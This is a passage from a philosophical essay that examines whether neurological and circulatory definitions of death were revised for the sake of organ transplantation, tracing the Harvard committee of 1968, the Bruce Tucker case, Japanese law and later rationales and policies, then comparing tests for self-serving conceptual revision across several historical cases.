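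Ebert objected to the June wording, warning that readers would think the committee wished to redefine death to make organs more available. He suggested the milder sentence about obsolete criteria and controversy that appeared in print. This could have been concealment, or the dean could have been correcting a sentence that misrepresented what the committee was doing. His letter fits both readings, since he called the sentence's connotation unfortunate without saying whether it was false.

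Murray's part is similarly hard to interpret. He crossed out "irreversible coma" in his copy of a draft and wrote in "death", the word a transplant surgeon needed. But he had also written to Beecher that the dying patient and the need for organs were "distinct and unrelated" problems, and that doctors had to decide when to declare death whether or not a transplant followed. In the next paragraph, he asked whether society could afford to lose the organs that people were burying. He may well have believed that the two problems were separate and still cared a great deal about when doctors would declare death.

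Some of the neurologists resisted. Raymond Adams objected to using the need for organs as an argument for redefining death. Schwab had pronounced a patient dead by these signs fourteen years earlier, but he now advised Beecher not to redefine death and to concentrate on agreeing what irreversible coma was. Beecher wavered. At one point he thought the diagnosis would permit doctors to withdraw treatment, "with death to follow", and at another he thought death could come while the heart was still beating.

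Years later, Belkin interviewed several of the participants. All but the neurosurgeon William Sweet denied that obtaining organs had been one of the committee's concerns. The denials are weak evidence, because people influenced by a wish to obtain organs would probably deny it just as sincerely. Sweet's answer is stronger evidence, since he had the same reason as the others to defend the committee, but it is one man's memory.

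### Where the historians disagree

*A change of heart and a change of mind* (Giacomini, 1997) makes the best-known case for the influence of transplantation, drawing on the committee's files, the London conference and earlier medical literature. Giacomini concludes that transplant interests, "perhaps more kidney than heart", were particularly influential in tailoring the final criteria. This is compatible with Machado and colleagues' account of where the concept came from, since doctors could have developed it in intensive care and then adapted it for surgeons. Even *Seeking an ethical and legal way of procuring transplantable organs*, which is hostile to the concept of brain death, traces it to the intensive care units of the 1950s and 1960s and criticizes others for later seizing on it for transplantation.

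Scholars mainly disagree about what happened at Harvard in the first half of 1968. Giacomini argues that the needs of transplantation affected both the clinical criteria and the decision to call the condition death. Belkin thinks this account is superficial and based on scant evidence, and that Beecher was extending his earlier work on protecting patients from useless medical intrusion. Wijdicks, who also studied the Harvard committee's papers, found that its transplant doctors' comments changed nothing of substance.

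The criteria can be compared with earlier ones by doctors who did and did not want organs. De Georgia lists both sets.

| | Schwab, 1963 | Alexandre, described in 1966 | Harvard, 1968 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexes | None | None | None |
| Pupils | Fixed and dilated | Dilated | Fixed and dilated |
| Breathing | None | None unaided | None during three minutes off the ventilator |
| EEG | Flat | Flat | Flat, where a machine is available |
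| Blood pressure | Not listed | Falling, despite more and more drugs | Not required |
| Repeat tests | Not listed | Not listed | After at least 24 hours |

The Harvard tests are close to Schwab's, so most of them can be explained without transplantation. They omit Alexandre's criterion of falling blood pressure, which would have excluded stable patients, who make better donors, but Schwab had omitted it too. Making the EEG optional is more suspicious, because it let the many hospitals without a machine declare patients dead. But it also has an innocent explanation, since neurologists were coming to see the brainstem as central to consciousness and thought the bedside tests were enough.

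The 24-hour wait suggests the opposite. Time observed in August 1968 that it appeared to rule out the prompt use of an accident victim's heart. Sweet then told the magazine that a doctor might give up hope much sooner for a patient with a massive head wound. He had also wanted the committee to rely on brainstem signs alone, but Schwab and Adams had refused. Belkin and Wijdicks therefore have the better case on the tests. Giacomini has the better case on the word "death", because a diagnosis of coma alone would have been no use to surgeons, and Murray was the one who wanted to replace "coma" with "death".

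Even there, transplantation is not the only possible explanation. Doctors also needed to be able to call a patient dead so they could turn off the ventilator without legal risk, and the committee gave this as its reason for declaring death first. De Georgia's argument can show that the committee didn't act mainly for surgeons, but not that the revision was independent of every practical benefit.

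### Kansas and the heart of Bruce Tucker

Transplantation had a large part in the acceptance of the committee's proposal, whatever the committee's own motives were. In 1970 Kansas became the first state to recognise brain death by statute, and Clinton reports that the transplant programme at the University of Kansas Medical Center had requested the law. Its drafter, Loren Taylor, was worried about a 1967 Kansas court decision that affirmed the circulatory definition, and wanted legal protection for doctors. Beecher opposed such statutes because he feared that legislators would restrict a quickly changing field, so the request is evidence of the Kansas surgeons' motives but not of the Harvard committee's.

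The statute gave two definitions of death. A person was dead when breathing and heartbeat had stopped and attempts at resuscitation were hopeless, or when there was no spontaneous brain function and further support would not succeed. Doctors had to pronounce death before they removed any vital organ. Critics disliked the explicit link to transplantation and the suggestion that there were two kinds of death. But both definitions applied "for all purposes", including criminal trials, so a patient's legal status did not depend on whether anyone wanted an organ.

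The first important American court case arose from an operation in Richmond, Virginia, about ten weeks before the Harvard report. Bruce Tucker, a 54-year-old Black man, arrived at the Medical College of Virginia on the evening of 24 May 1968 with severe head injuries from a fall. The trial judge, Christian Compton, later described what happened the next day.

| Time on 25 May | Event |
|---|---|
| Shortly after midnight | The heart surgeon Richard Lower reads Tucker's chart and learns that he is a possible donor |
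| 11:30 a.m. | Doctors put Tucker on a ventilator |
| 11:45 a.m. | The treating doctor notes that death is imminent |
| 1:00–2:00 p.m. | A neurologist makes a single EEG recording, which is flat, and considers Tucker neurologically dead |
| 3:30 p.m. | The treating doctor turns off the ventilator |
| 3:33 p.m. | Lower makes the first incision in the recipient, Joseph Klett |
| 3:35 p.m. | The treating doctor pronounces Tucker dead |
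| 4:32 p.m. | Surgeons remove Tucker's heart |

Nobody repeated Tucker's tests after 24 hours, a step the Harvard committee would soon recommend. He had been in the hospital for less than a day, and his family had not consented. The police failed to find any relatives, although his brother William worked within fifteen blocks of the hospital and William's business card was in Tucker's wallet. State law required a 24-hour search before anyone could use an unclaimed body, according to VCU's *The Case of Bruce Tucker and the First Heart Transplant in Virginia*, but the surgeons did not wait. Tucker's family learned from an undertaker that his heart was missing. Klett lived for six days after the transplant.

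William Tucker sued for wrongful death. During the trial in May 1972, Compton refused to dismiss the case and rejected the surgeons' neurological concept of death. He said that if courts adopted it generally, a defendant might be executed for murder while machines kept the victim's heart beating, and a wife might remarry while her husband had a pulse. He did not think "death" could mean one thing in transplant cases and another everywhere else, and he thought such a radical change should come from the legislature. His examples are a good check for dependence on payoff, because nobody in them stands to gain an organ.

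Compton later softened his position after hearing medical experts, some of whom were in Richmond for an international conference on transplantation. He told the jurors that they could consider brain death as well as the legal definition. The jury, seven white men, found for the surgeons. Converse (1975), in *But When Did He Die*, interprets the verdict as a finding, in effect, that death occurs when the brain dies. That may be right, but Compton had also let the jurors decide whether the surgeons or the fall had caused Tucker's death, so the verdict alone doesn't prove it. The case is troubling either way, because surgeons were preparing to use Tucker's heart before anyone had established that his brain was dead.

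### Japan's two kinds of patient

Japan came close to running the payoff test through legislation. Its first heart transplant, in 1968, led to accusations that the surgeon had experimented illegally and had misjudged the donor's death. Heart transplantation then became taboo for fifteen years, according to *Reconsidering Brain Death* (Morioka, 2001). Polls from the 1980s onwards usually found that 40 to 50% of people regarded brain death as death, and 20 to 40% did not. In 1997 parliament considered two bills. One treated brain death as death. The other treated a brain-dead patient as alive, but allowed surgeons to remove organs if the patient had agreed in advance and the family consented.

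The parliament passed a heavily revised version of the first bill, and the law came into force in October 1997. It allowed doctors to make a legal diagnosis of brain death only if the patient had recorded in writing a wish to donate organs and the family did not object. Any other patient was legally alive until the heart stopped. A patient with a donor card could therefore be declared dead while another with identical brain damage was still legally alive.

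Morioka defends Japan's law as a way of letting people choose between two reasonable views of death, but it did not offer that choice to everyone. Kato (2013) explains in *Conscience in health care and the definitions of death* that the law permitted the diagnosis only for obtaining organs, so a person who believed that brain death was death but did not want to donate would still count as alive. New Jersey's law, by contrast, is based on belief and treats brain death as death unless the patient has a religious objection, whether or not anyone wants an organ. In Japan, a brain-dead patient's legal status depended almost by definition on whether the diagnosis would yield organs. Aita (2011), in *New Organ Transplant Policies in Japan, Including the Family-Oriented Priority Donation Clause*, describes this double standard as a political compromise to make donation legal.

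Only 86 brain-dead patients became donors in more than twelve years under the law. In July 2009 the parliament revised it, with effect from July 2010, so that the family's consent is enough unless the patient has refused, and children can also be donors. Scholars disagree about whether the revision changed the definition of death. Aita argues that the revised law presupposes, without saying so, that brain death is death, because taking organs with only the family's consent would otherwise be murder. Kato holds instead that death is still judged by the heart and lungs by default, and that brain death counts only for donors. Morioka reads the law the same way on the web page *Brain Death and Transplantation in Japan*. Kato and Morioka seem to be right about the law's terms, since it still does not declare brain-dead patients dead when nobody proposes a transplant.

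Illinois once had a similar rule. In 1980 a child there suffered severe brain damage in a house fire, and his doctors believed he had died that day. Because nobody was going to transplant his organs, state law counted him as alive for another two months, until his heart stopped.

These laws show that legislators may accept neurological criteria only where doing so makes organs available. They don't show that the Harvard committee thought the same way, since it applied its criteria even to patients whose organs nobody could use. The rejected Japanese bill would have kept the meaning of "death" and openly made an exception to the dead donor rule. Surgeons would have had their organs, and the public could have debated whether to allow the exception.

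### How honest was the committee?

The committee disclosed its interest in organs in its opening paragraph, though in Ebert's milder words. It advised that transplant doctors take no part in diagnosing death, and the World Medical Association recommended the same separation in a declaration adopted in Sydney that August. Beecher also reported his critics' views publicly. According to the Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Death Committee Called Callous*, he told a scientific meeting that philosophers and theologians had called the definition "callous" and "dangerous".

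Schwab had collected cases of irreversible coma for years, and he had reached his view of them before surgeons had any use for the patients' organs. The committee's step from calling such patients irreversibly comatose to calling them dead is harder to defend as honest revision, in which the reviser arrives at the new meaning through the rationale. The members had barely stated a rationale, and the neurologist who knew the patients best had advised against the step. They did state clearly in print how useful it would be. They seem to have been candid about their reasons, but those reasons were mostly about usefulness.

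People can adopt a correct criterion because it is convenient and leave others to work out why it is correct, so the convenience of neurological criteria does not show that patients who meet them are alive. In 1981 a presidential commission tried to supply the missing rationale, arguing that without a functioning brain the body is no longer an integrated whole.

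## How neurological criteria for death have fared since 1981

The commission of 1981 recommended a model law, the Uniform Determination of Death Act, which a national body of law commissioners had published the year before. Under the Act, a person is dead who has sustained either

- "irreversible cessation of circulatory and respiratory functions", or
- "irreversible cessation of all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem".

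Doctors must determine death by accepted medical standards. Clinton shows that the drafters wanted a law that every state would pass, so they avoided explaining how the two conditions relate to each other. They mostly succeeded, since thirty-seven states now have the Act and the others recognise brain death in some other form.

The commission still had to explain why a person with a beating heart could be dead. *Controversies in the Determination of Death* (2008), a later report by the President's Council on Bioethics, repeats the commission's comparison with someone looking through a window to see whether anybody is in a room. Breathing and heartbeat are the usual window. When a ventilator obscures it, doctors must look into the same room through another window, the brain. The commission held that the brain could serve as a window on death because it integrates the body. Without a working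 brain, organs may function for a while but no longer form a living whole. The neurologist James Bernat and two colleagues made the same argument in 1981 and described a patient in this state as "merely a group of artificially maintained subsystems".

This rationale came with two predictions, that no patient who met the criteria would ever recover and that the patient's body would soon fail whatever doctors did to support it. The commission said an adult's heart would usually stop within two to ten days.

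### Patients do not recover

The prediction about recovery has held up well. None of Schwab's 90 patients survived, and in the American study of 187 patients, published in 1977, the only survivors were the two with drug intoxication. The Harvard committee had told doctors to rule out drugs nine years before that study appeared, so setting those two aside does not look like monster-barring.

Results like these rule out a high survival rate more firmly than a low one. If 3.3% of such patients could survive, a run of 90 deaths would still occur about one time in twenty. For the 185 patients in the later study, the corresponding survival rate is 1.6%.

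A more serious difficulty is that the diagnosis can bring about the outcome it predicts. Once doctors declare a patient dead, they usually turn off the ventilator or surgeons remove the organs, and no patient recovers after either. *Taking the pulse of brain death* (Gambardella, Nappi and colleagues, 2024) notes that media reports of alleged recoveries have strengthened this criticism. The best evidence against the criticism comes from patients whom doctors kept supporting after the diagnosis. Some of their bodies lasted for months or years, ample time to recover, but the President's Council on Bioethics reported that no correctly diagnosed patient had ever regained the ability to breathe or shown any sign of consciousness.

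### Bodies that did not fail

The same patients are the main evidence against the prediction about the body. In 1998 Alan Shewmon, a neurologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, published a survey of cases in which the heart kept beating for at least a week after the diagnosis. Joffe, Khaira and de Caen (2021) give his figures in *The intractable problems with brain death and possible solutions*. The weekly losses in the last column are calculated from those figures, assuming patients were lost at a steady rate between one row and the next.

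| Time since diagnosis | Patients who lasted this long | Average loss per week since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 161 | |
| 2 weeks | 67 | 58% |
| 4 weeks | 32 | 31% |
| 2 months | 15 | 15% |
| More than 6 months | 7 | 4% |

The losses slowed over time, though one might expect them to speed up if these bodies were breaking down without a brain. They must have slowed partly because the frailest patients died first, and some losses may reflect a decision to stop treatment. But Shewmon also found that individual patients became more stable. Some no longer needed drugs to maintain their blood pressure, and some went home with a ventilator, a feeding tube and good nursing.

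The longest case was a boy who developed meningitis at four. His heart stopped when he was 24, and the autopsy found no recognisable brain tissue. Other patients healed wounds, fought infections with a fever, grew in proportion or went through puberty. Some pregnant women's bodies carried a fetus until it could survive outside the womb. A 2003 review counted eleven attempts to support a pregnancy, lasting from 36 hours to 107 days. It found no reports of failed attempts, though doctors may be less likely to publish those.

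Eelco Wijdicks and Bernat called Shewmon's cases "anecdotes yearning for a denominator". Critics also suspected that doctors had misdiagnosed some of the patients. The complaint about the denominator is fair, since the survey can't show what share of brain-dead patients would last a week, let alone a year. Nobody is likely to find out, because the study would require keeping many patients on ventilators with no prospect of benefiting them. The commission's figure could therefore still be right about what usually happens.

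But the rationale needed more than that, because Bernat and his colleagues had claimed that loss of the whole brain was "perfectly correlated" with loss of the organism as a whole, and a single sound exception refutes that claim. They had also criticised the Act because, they argued, a standard of death must be adequate in every case, not just in the overwhelming majority. By that measure, the rarity of long survival is no defence. The autopsy also makes misdiagnosis an unlikely explanation for the survival of the boy who lived to 24.

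### Functions the tests do not look for

Another problem with the Act is that some patients whom doctors declare dead do not satisfy its wording. The hypothalamus, at the base of the brain, produces a hormone that stops the kidneys from losing too much water, and the nearby pituitary gland releases it. People who lack the hormone pass large amounts of dilute urine. Some brain-dead patients do not, which suggests that this part of the brain is still working. It probably survives because its blood supply lies outside the membrane around the brain, where the swelling that destroys the rest of the brain may not cut it off.

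The President's Council on Bioethics accepted this as a fair criticism, because these patients have not lost "all functions of the entire brain". It answered that a surviving gland doesn't settle whether the organism as a whole is still there. That may well be right, but doctors are then applying a narrower criterion than legislators enacted. The bedside tests look for consciousness, reflexes and breathing, and nobody checks the hormone before declaring death. "All functions" has come to mean the functions that doctors test for. As a result, some patients are eligible as donors who would not be if doctors applied the Act word for word. There is a respectable reason for the narrower reading, but adopting it openly would mean amending the Act.

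### The rationale of 2008

The President's Council on Bioethics conceded that critics had cast serious doubt on both claims behind the old rationale, that a brain-dead body loses its integration and that its circulation must stop within a definite time. Most members still concluded that brain-dead patients are dead, but many of them wanted a better argument, and the council supplied one.

On the new account, a living thing differs from a dead one because it has to work to stay in existence, by dealing with the world around it. This takes three capacities:

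- receiving stimuli from the surroundings
- acting on the surroundings to get what it needs
- feeling a need that drives it to act, though the need does not have to be conscious.

In human beings, either consciousness or the drive to breathe is enough to show that this work is going on. Someone with a severed spinal cord who needs a ventilator but is awake is alive, and so is a patient in a vegetative state, who breathes unaided and opens their eyes but seems unaware of anything. A person who has permanently lost both consciousness and the drive to breathe is dead, even if a ventilator keeps much of the body working. The ventilator only imitates breathing, because it moves air into the lungs without any drive from the body.

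A few members disagreed. They followed the philosopher Hans Jonas, who had argued in 1974 that nobody knows exactly where the line between life and death falls, and that doctors should therefore lean towards treating a patient as alive when in doubt. On this view, doctors could still turn off the ventilator if treatment was futile, but surgeons would have to wait until the heart had stopped before removing organs.

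### Repair or rescue?

The council kept the conclusion but replaced the reason for it. People do this both when they have decided in advance what they want to believe and when they are right but have explained it badly.

Joffe and colleagues think the council's new rationale is ad hoc and fails even at its intended purpose. A brain-dead body responds to its surroundings, for instance by clotting blood and healing the skin around a feeding tube. It also takes what it needs from food and gets rid of waste. If those processes don't count because they happen inside the body, it is hard to see why a fetus counts as alive. And an unfelt need that drives the body sounds to them like a soul under another name, which no biologist could test for.

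The new rationale also does badly by Lakatos's standard. The old one wrongly implied that the body would fail, while the new one implies nothing about how long the body will last, so another patient who survived for twenty years wouldn't count against it. Only a patient who regained consciousness or breathing would, and doctors had been predicting since the 1960s that this would not happen.

But the council accepted the evidence from Shewmon's patients and gave up the idea that the brain is the body's indispensable integrator. It could have protected that idea by following the critics who suspected that these patients had never been brain dead, which would have been monster-barring. The council kept the diagnosis, which still identifies a group of patients who differ from all others in never recovering. Biologists after Darwin did something similar with homology.

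The new rationale also had a partial precedent. The British neurologist Christopher Pallis had already singled out breathing and consciousness in defending the criteria used in Britain, although he drew on the Judeo-Christian idea of the soul as breath, while the council tried to ground the same choice in biology. The council refused to count patients in a vegetative state as dead, although that view would have produced the most organs. It also held that if the neurological criteria had no sound basis, surgeons should stop taking organs from donors with beating hearts, however inconvenient that would be.

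A different repair starts from one of Shewmon's comparisons. A patient whose spinal cord is cut at the top of the neck, and whose remaining nerve connections between brain and body have also stopped working, needs a ventilator and gets no more bodily help from the brain than a brain-dead patient does. Yet this patient is awake and obviously alive. If the two bodies are in the same condition, the difference between the patients can't lie in how well their organs work together, and the natural candidate is consciousness.

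The philosopher Robert Veatch argued in the 1970s that people die when they permanently lose consciousness. *Death as the Cessation of an Organism and the Moral Status Alternative* defends a similar view, on which patients die when they can no longer be harmed or wronged because they can't regain consciousness. The paper argues, as part of its case, that the biological alternatives are less scientific than they look. Biologists use several concepts of an organism and have not settled on one. Some writers define death as the point at which a body can no longer restore its internal balance, but on that definition a haemophiliac with a cut artery and nobody to help might be dead while still awake.

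This account explains why the brain matters and doesn't depend on what happens in the rest of the body, so Shewmon's cases aren't evidence against it. But it would also count patients in a permanent vegetative state as dead. These patients still breathe, and few people would be willing to bury them in that condition. Doctors also can't be sure who has lost consciousness for good. The council quotes an estimate that about a third of patients in a chronic vegetative state are misdiagnosed.

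Bernat responded with a single definition of death instead of narrowing death to the loss of the mind. In 1982 he, Charles Culver and Bernard Gert proposed a rival to the Act that defined all death as the irreversible loss of every function of the brain. According to Clinton, doctors could infer that loss from a prolonged absence of breathing and circulation if no machine was supporting the patient, but would otherwise have to test the brain. This definition is clearer than the Act because it explains why a stopped heart matters. The Harvard committee could have argued for it in 1968. The commission thought it an unnecessary break with tradition. The proposal's weak point is Bernat's reason for putting the brain first, that the brain integrates the body.

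The council's revision therefore seems honest, since the council admitted what had gone wrong and accepted conclusions that would reduce the supply of organs for transplant. Its new explanation, though, seems to preserve the neurological criterion more than it fixes the reasoning behind it. Permanent loss of consciousness is a better reason for calling brain-dead patients dead, but anyone who accepts that reason has to explain why other patients who have permanently lost consciousness should not also count as dead.

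### The attempt to revise the Act

The Uniform Law Commission, which had published the Act, set out to revise it in 2020 but stopped in 2023 without agreeing on a text. Clinton gives several reasons: doctors could not test for every function of the brain, better methods of resuscitation had made "irreversible" harder to apply, and more families were going to court to dispute the diagnosis. The drafting committee said it would keep hoping that "mid-level principles will become apparent", meaning rules that people with different philosophies could share. The Act had succeeded in 1980 because people could agree on such rules without agreeing on the reasons for them.

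*The Enigma of Brain Death*, a commentary on Clinton's article, attributes more of the commissioners' disagreement to evidence like Shewmon's. It argues that the disagreement became intractable because they came to see that biological life can continue for years after the diagnosis. If so, the failed prediction did have consequences, but only after more than twenty years.

Many neurologists would rather have left the concept of death out of the revision. While it was under way, the journal *Neurology* ran debates on the disputed points but none on what death is. Bernat explained that practising neurologists largely accept brain death and don't question its conceptual basis. Shewmon, in *The Fundamental Concept of Death*, replied that the concept is highly relevant to the criteria and tests they use. For example, whether doctors should test for the hormone depends on whether death is the loss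 of every brain function or only of those that make someone a living person, and laboratory tests can't settle that question.

### From "irreversible" to "permanent"

The Act's circulatory condition has also come under pressure. Some organ donors are not brain dead. In controlled donation after circulatory death, a family decides to end life support, the patient's heart stops, doctors wait a few minutes and declare death, and surgeons then remove the organs. American hospitals recorded 78 such donors in 1997 and 793 in 2007.

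The short wait makes it doubtful that circulation has stopped irreversibly. The President's Council on Bioethics describes surgeons in Denver who transplanted the hearts of three infants between 2004 and 2007. They waited three minutes after the heartbeat stopped in one case and 75 seconds in the other two. All three hearts beat again in other children, so they had not irreversibly stopped when doctors declared the donors dead. No one restarted them in the donors because the parents had decided against resuscitation.

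Many doctors therefore prefer the word "permanent". A function has stopped permanently if it will not return by itself and nobody is going to restore it. It has stopped irreversibly only if nobody could restore it. Suppose two people's hearts stopped five minutes ago, and both could be restarted. One person has asked not to be resuscitated, and paramedics are about to restart the other's heart. By the permanence standard, the first person is dead and the second isn't, although their bodies are in the same condition.

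There is a better case for this than for the old Japanese law, which made a patient's status depend on other people's plans, although the two sound alike. Doctors have never tried to restart every heart before signing a death certificate, so "permanent" describes the standard they already used in ordinary deaths, where nobody wanted an organ. A permanent loss also soon becomes irreversible. The remaining factual question is how long to wait before ruling out that the heart will restart by itself. *Foundations for consensus on establishing a unified definition of death* (Procaccio, Glazier and colleagues, 2026) cites a large study of patients taken off life support in which the longest pause before a heart restarted by itself was 4 minutes and 20 seconds. For that patient, a 75-second wait would have been too short, but five minutes would have been enough.

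### Restoring circulation in donors

A newer procedure makes even the word "permanent" harder to defend. In normothermic regional perfusion, doctors declare death after the heart has stopped, block the arteries to the brain, and then pump blood through the rest of the body. This keeps the organs in better condition, and the heart may start beating again inside the donor.

The American College of Physicians objected in 2021. Deseret News' *Innovative organ recovery practice is at the heart of medical ethics debate* (2024) quotes its argument that the declaration of death was "apparently inaccurate since circulation is restored". The college agreed that the patient is dead by the time surgeons take the organs, but said this was because doctors had stopped blood from reaching the brain. It proposed calling the procedure organ retrieval after "the induction of brain death".

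Transplant surgeons disagreed. In Relias Media's *Ethical Controversy Persists Over Organ Procurement Method*, Nader Moazami of New York University and his colleagues maintain that the procedure respects the legal definition of death, the dead donor rule, and the wishes of donors and their families. But the physicians have the stronger argument about current law. If circulation has stopped permanently only when nobody is going to restore it, a team with a pump ready to restore it can't truthfully say that it has stopped permanently.

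The surgeons' position is much stronger if only circulation to the brain matters. On Bernat's view that all death is brain death, a stopped heart matters only because it deprives the brain of blood, so a pump that supplies the rest of the body doesn't change whether the person is dead. Bernat published that view in the early 1980s, so nobody invented it to justify this procedure. Its popularity now is harder to separate from the procedure, because people restart the circulation of someone they have declared dead only to obtain organs, and without that purpose there would be little reason to replace the Act's circulatory condition.

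### The proposal of 2025

In July 2025 three doctors, Sandeep Jauhar, Snehal Patel and Deane Smith, went further, proposing in a New York Times essay to widen the definition of brain death to include irreversibly comatose patients on life support. They argued that the functions that matter most to a person's life are ones such as consciousness, memory and desire, and that someone who has lost them for good no longer exists as a person. They also wanted more organs for transplantation, and noted that the debate about restoring circulation would become moot under their definition. They quoted with approval the sentence about patients who were "still salvageable" that Ebert had objected to in the Harvard committee's draft.

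Jauhar and his colleagues were more candid about the benefit to organ transplantation than the committee's published report was, but the number of people waiting for a kidney isn't evidence about whether a comatose patient is dead. Their argument about consciousness does not depend on organs, and it deserves the same consideration as Veatch's.

Most of the answers to it date from the time of Veatch's version. Clinton reports that the philosopher Elizabeth Linehan replied to Veatch that treating a living person as a corpse is worse than treating a corpse as a living person, and that nobody can know that a brain with some remaining function has no consciousness. Another philosopher, Richard Roelofs, observed that no one doubts that a frog survives the removal of its brain tissue, and saw no reason to treat human beings differently. Roelofs's reply seems weaker, because a defender of Veatch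 can say that a frog may lack what matters in a person.

The medical reply is harder to answer. As the President's Council on Bioethics explains, patients who survive with less than total brain failure eventually come out of the coma. They open their eyes and have cycles of sleep and waking, and some turn out to be aware. Doctors who declared death during the coma would be relying on a forecast much less certain than the one for brain death, which no correctly diagnosed patient has yet proved wrong. The council had also considered widening the criteria for the sake of transplantation, and rejected the idea. One member, the theologian Gilbert Meilaender, wrote that the need for organs should not shape the criteria. By the same rule, he held that the difficulties for transplantation were no reason to dismiss the critics of brain death.

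### What 42 experts agreed on

In a survey that the European Society for Organ Transplantation published in September 2026, experts endorsed a similar principle. Procaccio and colleagues asked 42 experts from 18 countries to rate statements about death from 1 to 9, and counted a statement as agreed if at least 75% rated it 7 or higher. Forty-one completed a second round. They agreed that death should be defined "without regard for deceased donation", and that doctors should determine it the same way whether or not organ donation will follow. They also agreed that death is the permanent absence of brain function, which may result from a brain injury or from loss of blood flow to the brain.

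This agreement on something close to Bernat's view may not be disinterested. The society that commissioned the survey represents transplant professionals, and Bernat co-wrote the paper. A committee of eight wrote the statements and chose the experts. Of the 42 experts, 35 (83.3%) had published on organ donation or transplantation. If all 42 answered, 32 high ratings were enough for agreement, so those 35 could have secured agreement on any statement even if the other seven had rejected it.

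Experts who publish on donation don't necessarily profit from it. About half of the 42 experts were intensive care doctors, and none gave transplant surgery as their main specialty. They filled in the questionnaire separately, through an outside company. Their errors could still be correlated, since they work in the same field and nearly three-quarters had at least ten years' experience of donation or transplantation. If we guess a correlation of 0.25, as for the wetlands panel, the 42 experts count as about 3.7 independent judges.

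Some of what they agreed on would leave fewer organs for transplant. Surgeons must never begin removing organs before death, even if a dying patient has asked them to, and nobody may restore blood flow to a donor's brain. Other conclusions would make donation easier. Some European countries require a wait of up to 30 minutes after the heart stops, and the paper notes that a standard of five minutes could allow more successful donations. The brain-based definition also makes it possible to restore circulation in the rest of the body. The paper says openly that existing laws are inconsistent with this practice, and expresses hope that agreement on the new definition will lead countries to change those laws.

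The experts endorsed defining death without regard for donation, but they did so in a project about donation, and they also endorsed a definition that removes an obstacle to it. That doesn't make the definition wrong, but the paper lacks an argument that a person without brain function is dead, as distinct from reasons why it would be useful for everyone to say so. The experts also did not agree on which definition countries should adopt in law. To test the principle fairly, one would have to put statements on the same questions, written by somebody else, to neurologists, philosophers and biologists who have nothing to do with transplantation.

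### The American policy of November 2026

If death is the permanent absence of brain function, a donor counts as dead only if surgeons keep blood out of the brain. Stein (2026) reports in *An organ transplant controversy tests 'the dead donor rule'* that this has sometimes failed. Claire Morgan, a transplant surgeon who first brought such cases to the federal agency that oversees the organ system, said that teams had seen "signs of life" when blood reached the brain. A donor who shows such signs is not dead by the definition the surgeons prefer, so that definition can at least produce results its supporters do not want.

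The agency told the national transplant network to respond, and on 6 November the network's board approved the first uniform American rules for the procedure. Surgeons must now cut openings in the blocked arteries as well as clamp them, so that any blood that gets past the clamp drains before reaching the brain. The rules also advise against giving donors paralysing drugs, which would hide any movement.

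Raymond Lynch, who directs transplantation at the agency, told Stein that the procedure is safe and ethical if doctors do it properly. More than 109,000 Americans are waiting for an organ, and about 12 die each day because of the shortage. Morgan replied that most surgeons already both clamp and open the arteries, so the rules add little protection. The bioethicist Lainie Friedman Ross objected to the procedure itself, because declaring someone dead by circulatory criteria means that nobody will restore their circulation. Her objection concerns what doctors mean when they declare the donor dead, so better clamps would not resolve it. The board approved the rules as an emergency measure, before the public could comment, and they take effect on 6 December.

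## What the tests show when the cases are compared

The table below applies the four tests to one revision from each historical case: the 2006 definition of a planet, the 1991 wetland proposal, the Catholic Church's relaxed practice on interest since the 1830s, the 1973 removal of homosexuality from the list of mental disorders, and the 1968 Harvard criteria for death.

| Revision | Independence from payoff | Predictive gain | Disinterested agreement | Historical tests |
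|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planet | Mostly passes: a measure of orbital dominance existed before anyone found Eris | Mixed: informative about orbits, less so about the bodies | Fails: specialists still divide by field | Unclear: close to twentieth-century use, far from Galileo's, still in dispute |
| Wetland | Fails: landowners and the president both gained | Fails: land with the same water, soil and plants could get different answers | Fails: the panel of 1995 rejected it | Fails: by one estimate it excluded most of the Great Dismal Swamp |
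| Usury | Unclear: the benefit to lenders and the case for interest grew together | Hardly applies: the word states a prohibition | Leans towards failing: the advisers of 1745 upheld the old rule, but the pope had chosen them | Mostly fails: the exceptions swallowed the rule, though the practice has lasted |
| Homosexuality | Fails on proposal, mostly passes on acceptance: activists forced the issue, but most voters gained little | Passes: Hooker's results count against what the old diagnosis predicted | Weak pass: two of Hooker's judges worked blind, but the voters had all received one letter | Mixed: it reversed an old classification but has lasted |
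| Death | Mixed: the bedside tests owe little to transplantation, the word "death" owes more | Mixed: patients never recover, but some bodies lasted for years | Weak: neurologists on the committee objected, and most of the experts of 2026 had published on donation | Mixed: the criteria have lasted, but their first rationale has not |

Only the wetland proposal gets the same verdict from every test. The table suggests which way each test tends to err, but it can't show how often, because five famous disputes are not a random sample and nobody has a list of correct answers to check the verdicts against.

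### The errors each test makes

The test of independence from payoff is prone to rejecting sound revisions. Someone who relied on it alone in 1973 would have held the activists' interest against them and kept a diagnosis that the evidence did not support. The test also passes self-serving revisions when the payoff is hidden, or when everyone shares it and so nobody notices it.

The predictive gain test is more likely to pass a self-serving revision, partly because the reviser chooses the goal and partly because successful predictions can support a category without supporting its name. Doctors can predict that a patient who meets the Harvard criteria will never wake up, but they could have predicted this just as well if they had kept calling the condition irreversible coma. Surgeons needed it to be called death, and the predictions don't support that name. Anyone who finds a real category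 can attach a valuable word to it in the same way and cite the predictions as support.

The result of the disinterested agreement test depends on when someone applies it. Many of the psychiatrists who once considered homosexuality an illness probably had nothing to gain from that opinion, so a survey in 1960 would have counted against a sound revision. A survey in 1990 would have supported it, although homosexuality itself had not changed.

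The historical tests combine two standards, continuity and survival, that err in opposite directions. Continuity counts against any revision that corrects an old mistake, while survival counts in favour of whatever the winning side wanted. Using both does not cancel the errors, because a self-serving revision may pass both if it keeps the old wording and wins.

When the tests disagree, they may be judging different things. The activists' interest affects how far to trust them, and Hooker's results are evidence about whether they were right. In the case of death, the good predictions support the diagnosis, while the doubts about payoff mostly concern the committee's name for the condition.

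### Payoffs and purposes

People usually revise a concept for a purpose, so a critic could say that the payoff test is unfair to any revision that has one. Sally Haslanger's method of ameliorative analysis is based on purpose. The analyst asks what a concept is for, which of its purposes are legitimate, and what concept would best serve the legitimate ones.

Ball, in *Revisionary Analysis without Meaning Change (Or, Could Women Be Analytically Oppressed?)*, discusses Haslanger's best-known example. Someone is a woman, on this analysis, if three things are true:

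- people regularly observe or imagine that she has bodily features which they take as evidence of a female's role in reproduction
- the dominant ideology of her society marks people with those features as belonging in social positions that are in fact subordinate
- this plays a part in keeping her subordinate.

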